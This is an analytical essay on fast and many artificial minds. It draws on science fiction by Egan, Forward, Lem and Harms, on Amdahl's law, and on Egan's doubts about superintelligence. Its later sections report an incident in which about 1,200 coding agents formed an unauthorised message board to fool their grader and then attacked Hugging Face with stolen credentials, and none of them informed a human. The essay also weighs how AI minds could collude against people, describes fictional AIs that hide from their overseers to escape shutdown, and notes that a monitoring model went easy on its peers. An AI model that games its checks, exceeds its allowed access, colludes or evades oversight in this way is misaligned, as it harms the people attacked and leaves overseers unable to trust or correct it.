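A mind that runs *k* times faster than a person gets *k* seconds of thought every second. If *k* is a million, it gets 11.6 days of thought in a second, 114 years in an hour, and about 2,700 years in a day.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom says that a mind running a million times faster than ours could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. That is about right if the mind works without breaks, since eight hours at that speed amount to 913 years. The same passage describes a mind running ten thousand times faster than ours, which watches a friend's teacup fall for several hours and has time to read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.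 But a cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would be only 75 minutes for such a mind.

All this assumes that somebody can run a whole mind that fast. Bostrom points out that electronic components work about ten million times faster than neurons, but a simulated brain may not gain that much speed. If a component has to perform 170 million operations to simulate one step of one neuron, the simulated neuron will run 17 times slower than a real one.

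### Fast and slow minds in fiction

For most of Egan's *Permutation City*, an uploaded person, called a Copy, can run no faster than one-seventeenth the speed of a living person. A Copy who can afford the best hardware gets about 85 minutes of thought out of a day. Poorer Copies run slower still, and because computing power trades on a world market, they slow down further when the price rises. No one in the book worries that Copies will outthink humanity. A few are powerful anyway because they have kept the wealth they had when they were alive, and they fear that the living will turn against them.

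In *Diaspora*, minds in software live hundreds of times faster than people with bodies, and two of them have to slow down to talk to anyone on Earth. But they still have to wait for physical experiments. To test a theory about making tunnels through space, they spend centuries building a particle accelerator far larger than a planet. Despite all their time to think, they need the accelerator to discover that the theory is wrong and the tunnels are no shorter than the ordinary route.

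Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God", published in *Astounding* in April 1941, has a plot much like Daniel's. Kidder, a biochemist who lives on an island, creates tiny creatures called Neoterics, whose metabolism is so fast that he can watch generations go by. He sets them problems by changing the conditions in their tanks, then takes their inventions. Amazing Stories' *Retro Read* describes the central idea as "enforced evolution" and notes that Kidder doesn't want to rule the world, only to keep it away. The Neoterics eventually do this for him by covering the island with an impenetrable shield. Because their physical bodies move as fast as they think, they can also experiment quickly, which software cannot do without special equipment.

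The cheela in Robert Forward's *Dragon's Egg* (1980) have the same advantage. They are the size of sesame seeds and live on a neutron star, and their bodies run on nuclear reactions instead of chemistry, about a million times faster than ours. Forward supports this number in the book's *Technical Appendix*, which he presents as extracts from an encyclopedia published in 2064. The experts in it disagree about how to measure cheela time. The star turns about five times a second, and some experts count each turn as a day, which makes the cheela only 430,000 times faster than people. Others object that the cheela have no night and never sleep. A unit of 144 turns, or 28.7 seconds, works better as their year and gives a ratio of 1.1 million. A cheela lives for at most 90 of these units, or 43 minutes, which at a million to one is a plausible 82 years. The publisher's summary equates one Earth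 hour with "hundreds of their years", but it should be a little over one hundred.

When human visitors send the cheela their ship's library by laser, the text arrives at about five words per cheela second, slightly slower than most people read. The transmission takes half a day, which for the cheela is nearly 1,400 years. Soon after it ends, the cheela know more than the humans who taught them.

In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), humans are the fast minds. Stars begin to flicker in a code, which people decipher as a series of pictures, sent one every ten years by slow, not very bright aliens who are running our universe on a computer. Humanity studies the aliens' psychology, talks them into giving it access to their network, and persuades one of them to mix some vials that arrive by post. The mixture forms tiny machines, which humanity uses to escape. Yudkowsky never states a speed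 factor, but he says the escape takes three alien days and half a billion human years, a ratio of about 61 billion to one. At that rate, the ten years between pictures last about five thousandths of a second for the aliens, a reasonable interval for a fast camera.

| Story | Speed of the artificial or alien minds compared with the outside world | What they get from one outside day |
|---|---|---|
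| *Permutation City* | 17 times slower at best | 85 minutes |
| *Diaspora* | hundreds of times faster | months or years |
| *Dragon's Egg* | about a million times faster | 2,700 years |
| "Crystal Nights" | millions of times faster | several thousand years |
| *That Alien Message* | about 61 billion times faster | 167 million years |

(In the last row, the minds inside the computer are human.)

Yudkowsky's humans win through more than speed. Their average IQ is 140, there are billions of them, and the aliens' Einsteins would be on the level of our undergraduates. Because he gives them all three of Bostrom's advantages, readers can't learn from the story how much speed alone would have helped them.

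### From speed to power

Suppose someone builds a mind with ordinary human abilities and runs it a million times faster. The speed makes it dangerous only if the extra thinking produces extra results. That is likely if the mind is proving theorems or planning a robbery. It is less likely if the problem needs a better idea than the mind can have, or a fact that nobody has collected.

A large lead is frightening at the next step, when the mind has to turn its results into power before anyone can react. On the day the Phites leave, Lucien has six atomic physicists on his team and estimates that the Phites have about a thousand times as many. He says that by the time his people understand one experiment, the Phites will be doing something else. If he took ten seconds to read a warning and freeze the crystal, the Phites would have nearly four months to finish what they were doing.

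The argument also holds only if the makers cannot or will not slow the machine down. Daniel can, and he slows Sapphire to a human pace when he wants to talk to Primo. When the Phites' new language makes them harder to follow, Lucien slows their world so the Thought Police can keep up. But on the last day, Daniel forbids him to slow it because that might spoil the experiments.

The Phites never take control of their clock, because Daniel is in a hurry and keeps it running fast for them. I think this is the most useful part of the story for anyone worried about speed. A company that has paid for a fast system will be under similar pressure, since slowing it to a speed people can follow would mean losing most of what it paid for.

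Finally, the fast mind has to want something its makers would object to. Speed doesn't cause this. The cheela, for example, overtake the humans who taught them but remain friendly.

### What cannot be hurried

The usual objection to this argument is that thinking is only part of most projects. Cells take days to grow and metal takes time to cool, however fast the person waiting for them can think. Computer engineers have a formula for this, named after Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967 about computers that divide work among many processors. If a share *s* of the original time cannot be shortened and the rest goes *k* times faster, then

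overall gain = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

If a research project takes ten years and 1% of that time, about five weeks, is spent waiting for experiments, a mind that thinks a million times faster would finish the project 99.99 times faster. Even thinking a billion times faster would keep the overall speedup below 100, because the five weeks of waiting would remain. If half of the ten years were spent waiting, no mind could finish in less than five years.

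This limits the argument but doesn't refute it. A group that finishes ten years of work in five weeks will still beat any human competitor. Amdahl's law also assumes the project is fixed, but a mind that experiences five weeks as about 100,000 years has a strong reason to look for a different project that involves less waiting. It could run many experiments at once, simulate some of them, or find the answer in published work, though none of these is certain to work.

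Egan built his plot around this problem. The Phites' laboratory, which Daniel calls the Play Pen, is a vacuum chamber that holds a microscope with fifty thousand separately movable tips, along with lasers, light detectors, and thousands of tiny wells stocked with samples of every stable element. It stands centimetres from the crystals because even a short delay matters at that speed. If it were in Daniel's Houston office, a signal from San Francisco would take nearly nine thousandths of a second to reach it at the speed of light, which is almost two and a half hours each way to a mind running a million times faster than ours. Small things also move and react faster than large ones, so the Phites can do chemistry in what feels to them like a tolerable time, and the fifty thousand tips let them do many experiments at once.

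Even so, the laboratory seems to slow the Phites down. In under a day they go from chemical bonds to the quarks inside protons, and then to every known kind of matter particle. Human physicists took about two centuries to get from Dalton's atoms to the same point. But at a million to one, half a day for us is nearly 1,400 years for the Phites, and thousands of them are working on the problem with most of the mathematics already known. Measured in their own years, they progress much more slowly than we did. Egan doesn't explain this, and he may not have done the calculation, but we would expect it if they spend most of their time waiting for the equipment.

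The Phites think too fast for real astronomy to be practical. When they start to probe their surroundings with radiation, Daniel considers buying them time on a large telescope, but realises that if it took five minutes to turn, they would wait nine and a half years before they could look at anything. He is unwilling to slow them down, because he would grow old while they explored the sky, and he imagines them asking next for space probes on thirty-year missions. He thinks it might be better to give them some astronomy books and star maps.

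That would solve much of their problem, because a fast mind with a library doesn't have to repeat the slow work that produced the library. The fast mind would still depend on slow people for its facts, at least at first. Yudkowsky's humans do the same after their break-in, reading the aliens' physics papers and learning more from the experiments than the aliens had. They then use their first tiny machines to build better ones until they can finally do things "at a reasonable speed". Both writers treat the outside world as an obstacle that the fast minds get past by building something small.

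### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks a mind could also get around the obstacle by needing far less data. He argues in *That Alien Message* that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

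In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* He grants that the first few frames would teach a clever machine a great deal. From two pictures in which the apple has turned slightly, it might infer that the objects are solid and three-dimensional, and from a third it could begin to consider acceleration. After that the returns fall quickly, and frame 21 adds hardly anything to the first 20. More pixels don't help either if they contain no new information.

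His main objection is that the pictures contain almost no information about gravity. Newton's law says that any two masses attract each other, but two falling apples fall side by side without noticeably moving towards each other. To someone who has never heard of the Earth, that looks like evidence against Newton. To keep the theory, the machine would have to suppose that an object vastly heavier than anything in view is off screen.

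The apples do attract each other, but far too weakly for the machine to detect. For two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10<sup>−12</sup> newtons, and in ten seconds each would move about a billionth of a metre. (He gives a distance ten times smaller, apparently because he forgot to divide the force by the mass, but the correction doesn't change the conclusion.) A light breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. To measure this kind of attraction, Henry Cavendish needed very heavy balls, a delicate balance, and an enclosure to keep out the wind. General relativity would be even harder to infer, because much of the early evidence for it came from tiny discrepancies in Mercury's orbit and from starlight bending near the Sun.

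Near the end, he reveals that the apple and the grass in his illustrations are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Any machine that deduced general relativity from them would be wrong about the world they came from.

Part of this misses Yudkowsky's claim, because titotal takes him to mean that general relativity would have a fairly high probability, when he said only that it would be on the list. A mind that has explored a lot of mathematics could well have the equations on a list before it sees an apple. But being on a long list does little to identify the right theory. Picking one theory out of a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits of evidence, and those bits must depend on which theory is true. Yudkowsky includes this condition in his own summary of the theoretical limits, where he says that a bit with no correlation to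 some quantity carries no information about it.

The events of his story are also closer to titotal's view than the moral he draws from them is. The first three pictures change people's theories a good deal, the fourth adds little, and the next three look much as everyone expected. Thousands of years later, humanity still doesn't fully know the aliens' physics, and it learns the rest by reading about experiments the aliens have done.

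In titotal's view, pure thought cannot replace observation. He accepts that an AI could work out the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the same information, and that no real system would be limited to two pictures. Today's language models train on an enormous amount of text, including the published results of several centuries of experiments, so the dispute about the apple has little bearing on what they could infer from it. The dispute matters more for questions that no one has yet done the experiment to answer, such as whether a new drug is safe.

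### Evidence from 2026

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 gave results in hours, meaning the time a skilled person would need to do the same work. The model itself could have taken ten minutes or two days, so in Bostrom's terms the results are better evidence of its quality than of its speed.

A fast mind also has little to wait for in these tasks, because a computer can often test code in seconds, much as the Phites can learn about atoms quickly with the Play Pen. A biologist who has to grow a culture for a week must wait, as the Phites do with the telescope. Results on coding tasks may therefore exaggerate how much AI will speed up research in general.

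The model's cheating did cause one delay that affects coding too, because someone had to work out which results were genuine. Suppose a model does a 40-hour job in one minute, but a person needs four hours to check that it didn't cheat. The job then gets done only about ten times faster, and a faster model would barely change that. A company could remove the delay by having another model do the checking, as Daniel did with the Thought Police, or by skipping the checks, as he did on the last day.

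Breaking into computers involves even less waiting than research, because the target responds in milliseconds and an attacker can find out immediately whether an attempt has worked. Defenders may need hours to notice the attack and agree on what to do. OpenAI's agents did not need to build a laboratory before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

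## How artificial minds deal with one another

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, sharing what they found and dividing up the work, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Most arguments about AI risk begin with a single machine and its makers, as Bostrom's example of a machine that calculates pi does. Once many artificial minds exist, people's safety depends partly on how those minds treat one another. If minds with different goals keep each other in check, people might be fairly safe without being able to trust any of them. If they work together, people will face something stronger than any one machine.

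Fiction offers several models of a society of artificial minds. Greg Egan has written about software citizens with rights and about software characters who conspire against an owner. Stanisław Lem imagined simulated beings who debate what they owe their maker, and Max Harms put rival goals inside one robot.

### Citizens with rights

In *Diaspora*, most of the solar system's minds live in polises, communities of software people with their own computers and customs. In the opening chapter, which *Interzone* published separately as *Orphanogenesis* (1997), a program in Konishi polis grows Yatima, who has no parents, from a randomly mutated seed. Once Yatima becomes self-aware, the polis grants Yatima citizenship, and after that nobody can alter Yatima's mind without Yatima's consent.

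Konishi can enforce this without police. The polis runs every citizen's mind and controls what each program can access, so it can block an assault the way a chess program blocks an illegal move. The same protection means that a citizen who goes mad and can no longer ask for help will stay mad, because nobody else has the power to step in.

Each citizen also has a guaranteed share of the computing power, which leaves little to fight over. Those who want a different sort of life can move to another polis. Konishi's citizens mostly turn inward, while Carter-Zimmerman's want to understand the physical universe, and Yatima eventually joins them. When Carter-Zimmerman sets out to explore the stars, its citizens make a thousand copies of the whole polis and send them to different places, so they don't have to agree on a destination.

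They treat humans with bodies decently too. When astronomers learn that two colliding neutron stars will bathe the Earth in gamma rays, Yatima and a friend go down to warn its inhabitants and offer to copy them into software. Many suspect a trick, which is understandable because accepting the offer would mean becoming like the visitors.

Peace in Egan's Konishi depends on an operating system that no citizen can subvert and on citizens who don't want much more than they have. One character dismisses conquering the galaxy as what bacteria with spaceships would do, but Bostrom's pi calculator would try to do it too, and would accept its fair share of Konishi's processors only until it could take more. Egan shows how minds with different tastes can live together once somebody has made force impossible, but not how they would manage if one of them were looking for a flaw in the system.

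### Characters who hide from their owner

According to AustLit, a database of Australian writing, "Bit Players" (2014) opens with a woman waking in a world where gravity pulls sideways. She has no memory of her past and begins to doubt the official explanation. In an extract in Egan's *Miscellaneous Fiction*, another character, Gerther, tells the woman, Sagreda, that they are in a game and are "part of the scenery". Gerther says any bright ten-year-old could see through the place, but a character who lets a customer know this gets deleted.

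The characters therefore keep up the act in front of customers and talk freely when no customer is there. The company built them cheaply from data on many human brains, so they think like people and feel as people would about being deleted. In "3-adica" (2018), Sagreda and her companion Mathis have learned to slip from one game to another, and they head for a strange mathematical world where they hope to be left alone. In "Instantiation" (2019), the company is in financial trouble. If it closes, everyone inside will die, so a larger group plans an escape to computers outside.

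The characters have little need to punish one another, since the company's deletions already discourage carelessness. Their political problem is also unusually simple, because all of them want to go on living, the same owner threatens all of them, and none would gain anything by betraying the group. A less negligent owner could notice the conspiracy and make it much harder to sustain by promising a comfortable world to the first character who reported it.

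### "I will not serve"

Lem's "Non Serviam", from his collection *A Perfect Vacuum* (1971), is a review of an imaginary book. The book's supposed author, Professor Dobb, breeds "personoids", conscious beings who live in a mathematical world inside a computer. They learn to speak by living in groups. Over the generations they start to argue about whether somebody made them, and what they would owe him if he did.

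In Stanisław Lem's "Non Serviam" (Latin for "I will not serve"), an artificial mind called ADAN argues roughly that if he and his fellow minds have no maker, they owe him nothing. If they have one, he chose to leave no proof of himself, so a just maker couldn't punish them for doubting. If he would punish them anyway, he is unjust, and serving him wouldn't make them safe. ADAN concludes that they should work out how to treat one another without bringing a maker into it.

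The personoids never agree on whether to believe in a creator, and Dobb leaves both sides alone. He thinks ADAN is right. He could add an afterlife to their world and reward the faithful in it, but he would be ashamed to, and he doesn't think that creating them gives him a claim on their love. Dobb shows a restraint that Daniel Cliff lacks. But he expects that his university will one day tire of paying for the electricity, and then he will have to switch the personoids off.

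ADAN's argument removes one reason for loyalty but gives no reason to revolt. An employee who decides she owes the company's founder nothing may still keep doing her job. Lem also keeps the personoids unaware of the electricity bill. If they knew about it, they would have a more urgent concern than gratitude, and believers and doubters might quickly unite.

### Several goals in one body

In Harms's novel *Crystal Society* (2016), visitors to a laboratory meet a single android, Socrates, whose computer runs several minds that call one another siblings. Face, the narrator, wants people to know and admire it. Growth wants power and resources, Wiki wants knowledge, Safety wants protection from harm, and Dream wants to be creative.

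The sibling minds share one body, Socrates, and bid for control of it with a currency called strength, which they earn by doing things the others value. If Face wants Socrates to chat with a visitor while Wiki wants it to read, the higher bidder wins but has less to spend next time. Another sibling, Advocate, guards against attempts by one sibling to kill another.

The siblings, the minds inside the robot Socrates, compete constantly over what it does next, but the scientists threaten all of them because they can alter the robot or shut it down. After a shutdown, Growth couldn't gather resources and nobody would admire Face. The siblings therefore cooperate to hide their intentions and get Socrates away from the laboratory, so their rivalry doesn't protect the scientists.

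### Would they check one another or combine?

People who expect artificial minds to check one another can argue as follows:

1. There will be many such minds with different goals, and none will be strong enough to take over alone.
2. Each would lose heavily if another took over, so each has a reason to watch the rest.
3. Minds of similar ability can detect schemes that people would miss.
4. People own property and run courts, and can offer a better deal for loyalty than any conspiracy can.

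The opposite argument starts from instrumental convergence:

1. Minds with different final goals all have reason to want human control out of the way.
2. They can talk to one another quickly, in ways that people can't follow.
3. They can make promises to one another that will still hold once people are out of the way.
4. By dividing everything among themselves, they would get more than people would pay them to stay loyal.

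Both arguments assume that the minds differ. Copies of one model may not differ enough for rivalry to protect anyone, since two machines that both want more decimals of pi have no reason to oppose each other. Copies can still be rivals if each has a goal about itself, such as getting a high mark for its own work.

A common origin also affects how well a group can keep a secret. If each of *n* conspirators has an independent probability *q* of informing, the chance that nobody does is

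(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each member of a group independently has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, a group of 100 keeps it 37% of the time, and a group of 1,200 does so about six times in a million. This is why large human conspiracies usually leak. But copies of a model don't decide independently. If one copy would keep quiet in a given situation, most of the others probably would too, so 1,200 copies might be hardly more likely to leak than one. This similarity could also help people, because a developer who managed to give a model a firm habit of reporting trouble would give it to all 1,200 copies.

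Easy communication doesn't clearly favour conspirators or those who would expose them, because a mind that wants to warn people needs a way to reach them as much as a conspirator needs a way to reach its partners. Who can listen also matters a good deal, as Daniel's team found when the Phites changed their language.

Conspirators have a harder time enforcing promises than business partners do. Business partners can sue, but after a takeover there is no court, and the strongest member can keep everything. AI systems might get around this by letting one another inspect their code, or by helping to build a successor that pursues an agreed mixture of everyone's goals. The inspectors would have to know that the code they saw was the code that would run, and understand what it would do. People face nearly the same problem when they check an AI system's goals. If it is hard for machines too, they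 will struggle to trust one another in the long run, though they could still cooperate for a week, since that requires much less trust.

Suppose *n* artificial minds plot against people as equal partners and would succeed with probability *p*. They would divide everything if they succeeded and get nothing if they failed, so each expects a share of *p*/*n*. With ten partners and a 50% chance of success, that is 5%, so a mind that values resources in proportion to their amount would stay loyal to people if they offered it anything more than 5%. Keeping all ten loyal this way would take more than half of everything. But if one informer is enough to ruin the plot, people need to make the offer to only one mind, and the share they must offer shrinks as the number of partners grows.

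People might also secure a mind's loyalty with a smaller offer, since a mind with modest wants could prefer a guaranteed 1% share to an even chance of 10%. Whatever the size of the offer, the mind has to believe that people will honor it. A mind whose owner can delete it the next morning has little reason to trust the owner's word, and this may be the weakest point in the case for mutual checking. People could strengthen that case by giving such minds enforceable rights, but they would also give up some control.

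Each of the writers settles several of these matters by choosing the setting:

| Story | Shared origin | Communication | Promises | Dealings with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Diaspora* | Software minds with varied values | Fast and open | The operating system enforces rights | People own little that citizens need |
| "Bit Players" and its sequels | Minds built from human brains | Private when no customer is present | Everyone faces the same threat | The owner offers only deletion |
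| "Non Serviam" | One maker and one world | Dobb can follow the debates | Nothing requires any | The personoids never meet Dobb |
| *Crystal Society* | Different goals in one machine | Fast, though siblings keep secrets | A currency and a shared body | Scientists can alter the machine or shut it down |

Harms's story comes closest to the case both arguments are about, because its sibling minds want sharply different things. But they can't leave the body they share, so if Growth betrays Face, it must still live with Face the next day. This makes good behaviour easier to sustain. Two AI systems that belong to competing companies would have no such tie. None of these stories has a plot that depends on people rewarding one mind for informing on the others, so readers can't learn from them whether that would work.

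### Twelve hundred agents

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, each on its own task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers how some of them behaved between 7 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

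The board began when an agent asked whether others had any ideas for breaking into its target, having concluded that the method its instructions required couldn't work. The test's developers say this is true of some 30–40% of the targets, which they hadn't intended. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

The agents soon divided the work. The one that founded the board had limited resources left for its run, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer delegated, and while active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it.

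The agents also developed rules for shared files and jobs. One agent would "own" a file or job, and others could post a hold or a veto. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner went silent. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could install it. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and installed the copy when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. At other times the rules were a formality. One agent invited vetoes on a riskier plan but allowed only about 40 seconds for them.

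Later, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent an order. At least 19 agents posted the keys for this, and they sent 429 signed messages. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The agents worked out these arrangements, which would be familiar to people who share a workspace, in about four days.

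The agents carried out the attack because they wanted to pass the test. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task, but they believed the program that marked their work would also check how they had got it. They spent most of their later effort trying to fool that program, and Greenblatt (2026), in his own summary of the findings, calls the attack an offshoot of this cheating. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 said one reason was to get information about the marking program or access to it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents feared, and the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night.

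This fits the start of the argument for combining. The agents had different tasks, and in that sense different goals, but nearly all of them faced the same obstacle. Many also helped others even though doing so left them worse off, which is more than the argument requires.

Some experiments were likely to ruin the run of whichever agent tried them. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had little time left or thought they had already spoiled their chances. One recruiter told an agent that it had nothing to lose and could "save hundreds". The agent had promised to take part, then tried to put it off. It reasoned that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness and the benefit to others favoured going ahead, and it apparently decided to do so. Other agents did end their own runs this way. But the agent that first proposed one of these experiments,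 which several others then tried, dropped its own version minutes before it was due because the risk to its score was too high.

Wijk and colleagues noticed hardly any bargaining and no obvious freeloading among the agents. Altruism is one possible explanation, and the agents sometimes used the word. They may also have treated requests on the board as instructions, because an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. In addition, an agent that thinks its score is already zero gives up little by helping. The investigation was too narrow to distinguish between these explanations.

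### Who told on whom

The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it.

The agents did check one another on some points. One asked the board for consent to e-mail a real researcher and request access to a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea because it would be manipulating a person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed it had apparently also made the attack on Hugging Face possible, so although it had limits, they were much looser than the ones OpenAI would have set.

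No agent told a human. The investigators searched about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to reach anybody and didn't look for one. A few took their concerns to the message board, treating it as a reasonable authority. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of telling a human, about a dozen would have done so. But around 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model, so their silence is closer to one decision made many times than to 1,200 separate ones.

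For the same reason, the incident is weak evidence about minds with really different goals. The remaining 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model from the same company, and they cooperated too. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report on the incident is that persistence, though valuable, can amplify misalignment. The research model was unusually persistent, and a less persistent one might have given up on an impossible task before it found other agents. Wijk and colleagues report that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards, so the behaviour isn't unique to this model.

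Experiments with older models suggest that some cooperate much more than others. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game in which a player can give up resources so that another player gains twice as much. Later generations inherited successful strategies. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over time, and did even better when they could spend resources to punish others. Groups running on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash did not learn to cooperate in this way.

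Outsiders may not benefit when agents get along. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing firms. The models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Seeing each other's past prices was enough for them to do this without secret messages or promises.

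### One model judging another

The investigation also tested whether one AI system will check another. The three investigators had six days to study the records, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that a small share of the attackers had run on, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

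The AI that reviewed the agents' records was useful but too sympathetic to them. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one record, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label. The first analysis did not plainly call this malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy of the AI replied that the first analysis might have overstated the seriousness of the behaviour, because the other agents on the board had approved of what the agent did.

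The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, though they doubt that they would have noticed. Even honest reports from it could have been a poor check. A similar mind could see what the agent had done and still describe it too kindly, even if similar minds are good at catching one another's schemes, as the case for mutual checking requires. An auditor who has spent years in his clients' profession may likewise accept excuses that would astonish an outsider. A model from another company might judge more harshly but understand less of what it read, because the agents wrote to each other in abbreviated messages that they seemed to grasp at once and that people found hard to follow.

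## Egan's doubts about superintelligence and the replies

The investigators who struggled with the agents' shorthand had only six days. They would probably have understood it with more time, and Greg Egan suspects that people could eventually understand any other mind. He also does not believe that AI threatens humanity's existence, yet he is a favourite among people who do. Yudkowsky has called *Permutation City* the best science fiction book ever written and said that *Diaspora* changed how he thought about the Singularity. *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, a LessWrong post, reprints part of a review that quotes both remarks and describes how Egan had just mocked Yudkowsky's circle in a novel.

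### A very large notebook

Egan explained his view to Russell Blackford for the magazine *Aurealis*, and Blackford published an extract in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Egan starts from Turing completeness. A computer that can perform a few basic operations can do any calculation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Egan's 1988 Amiga could do nearly everything his 2008 iMac did, if he were willing to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects the same is true of minds capable of abstract reasoning. Some think faster or know more facts, but all of them use the same general-purpose tools. If so, people could understand whatever billion-year-old aliens had to say, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

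As an argument about AI, this becomes:

1. Any mind above a certain threshold can understand whatever any other mind can, given enough time and memory.
2. Humans are above the threshold.
3. An AI could therefore be faster than us or hold more information, but its thoughts could not be permanently beyond us.
4. It is therefore very unlikely that an AI will improve itself until people are helpless against it.

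Egan makes the first three claims in the interview, where the other minds are aliens. Readers trying to explain why he dismisses AI risk largely reconstructed the last step. One of them, in a LessWrong thread called *What To Do*, remembered him arguing from the halting problem, Turing's proof that no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop. The reader had no links to support this, and Egan may have had other reasons.

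### Following the steps and getting the point

A person with a pencil can carry out any program by hand. Suppose an AI performs 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second and the person manages one. The person would need about 32 million years to work through one second of the AI's thought, and at the end might have no idea what the thought was about.

Commenters made this objection under *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, a LessWrong post about what it would mean for a mind to be beyond us. One wrote that, given infinite time and paper, someone could train a chimp to simulate a human brain, but chimps and people would still differ hugely in ability. Another said that if he were running a program by hand, he wouldn't claim to understand everything it did.

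If Egan meant only that people could simulate a superior mind, he would be right, but it would hardly matter. His remark about general-purpose tools suggests a stronger claim, which a defender in the same thread made explicit. On this view, anyone who can reliably get from one equation to the next can follow a proof of any length, even if they can hold only a few lines in their head. Paper extends their memory and attention span, and there may be no limit to how much such aids can help.

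The defender's examples include the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians proved it by having a computer check a large number of cases. The proof shows how much people can do with aids, but someone who patiently checked every case would know that the theorem was true and might still not see why.

Harald Striepe, commenting on Blackford's post, argued that understanding a complicated relationship requires holding enough of it in mind at once, and that a notebook doesn't make this possible. People partly overcome this limit by combining many steps into one idea. An accountant who hears "depreciation", for example, doesn't work through every year of a van's falling value. Egan's premise would withstand this objection if every idea could be condensed enough for a person to hold in mind, but Turing's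 work doesn't show that this is possible.

### Where the threshold lies

Some people never manage to learn linear algebra, although they could learn to carry out a simple computer's operations by hand. Egan's defender accepted that some people might therefore be above the threshold and others below it. The premise would then hold only for people who can handle symbols reliably, and everyone else would have to take their word for what the AI was thinking.

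Another commenter found it suspicious that the highest level of general intelligence should be exactly the level at which hominids could build an agricultural civilisation. The commenter thought it simpler to suppose that there are many levels, and that our ancestors got smarter until they reached the one required for farming. But if symbolic reasoning made civilisation possible, the match isn't a coincidence, because any species would start building cities soon after it acquired that ability. Computing also offers a precedent for a threshold with nothing above it. Very simple machines are Turing complete, and faster ones can't compute anything the simple ones couldn't compute eventually.

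Recent philosophy gives Egan's threshold less support. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on an article by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who think that today's AI fits a reasonable definition of general intelligence but that any exact threshold for it is arbitrary. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea of a single scale running from narrow AI through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. It predicts that AI will be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, and will make surprising errors even in subjects where it excels. If so, Egan is wrong to expect every mind to use the same set of tools, and others are wrong to expect AI to surpass us on every measure at once.

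Even minds on what Egan calls "an equal footing" can be badly mismatched. One of Blackford's commenters pointed out that the chess program Rybka played about 400 rating points better than Chessmaster on the same hardware. Under the Elo system that chess players use, the stronger side's expected score per game is then

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−400/400</sup>) ≈ 0.91.

Given enough time, the computer running Chessmaster could work out any move that Rybka finds. But in a timed game, Chessmaster would score only about one point in eleven against Rybka.

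### Comprehensible but dangerous

Egan acknowledges that speed matters when he says the Amiga could match the iMac except at responding to external events in real time. This exception is large because auctions, battles and computer break-ins all take place in real time, and an opponent is unlikely to wait while we work through a problem in a notebook.

A commenter in the *What To Do* thread granted for the sake of argument that no mind could be better than ours in kind. The commenter argued that AIs could still think millions of times faster, copy themselves quickly, coordinate better than people do, and match the best performance ever seen in every field. Human growth rates changed enormously in the Industrial Revolution, though human brains stayed the same. The commenter did not see how even extreme confidence in Egan's premise would rule out an explosion in AI capabilities.

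A simple model supports the commenter. Suppose an AI can design successors that are faster than it but no deeper. It spends a year designing one that is twice as fast, which needs only six months to design the next, and so on. The total is

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 years,

by which time there is no limit on the speed. Nothing like this could really happen, because somebody has to manufacture the hardware. If each generation also needed three months in a chip factory, no step could ever take less than three months. But this objection comes from the factory and has nothing to do with whether people could understand the result.

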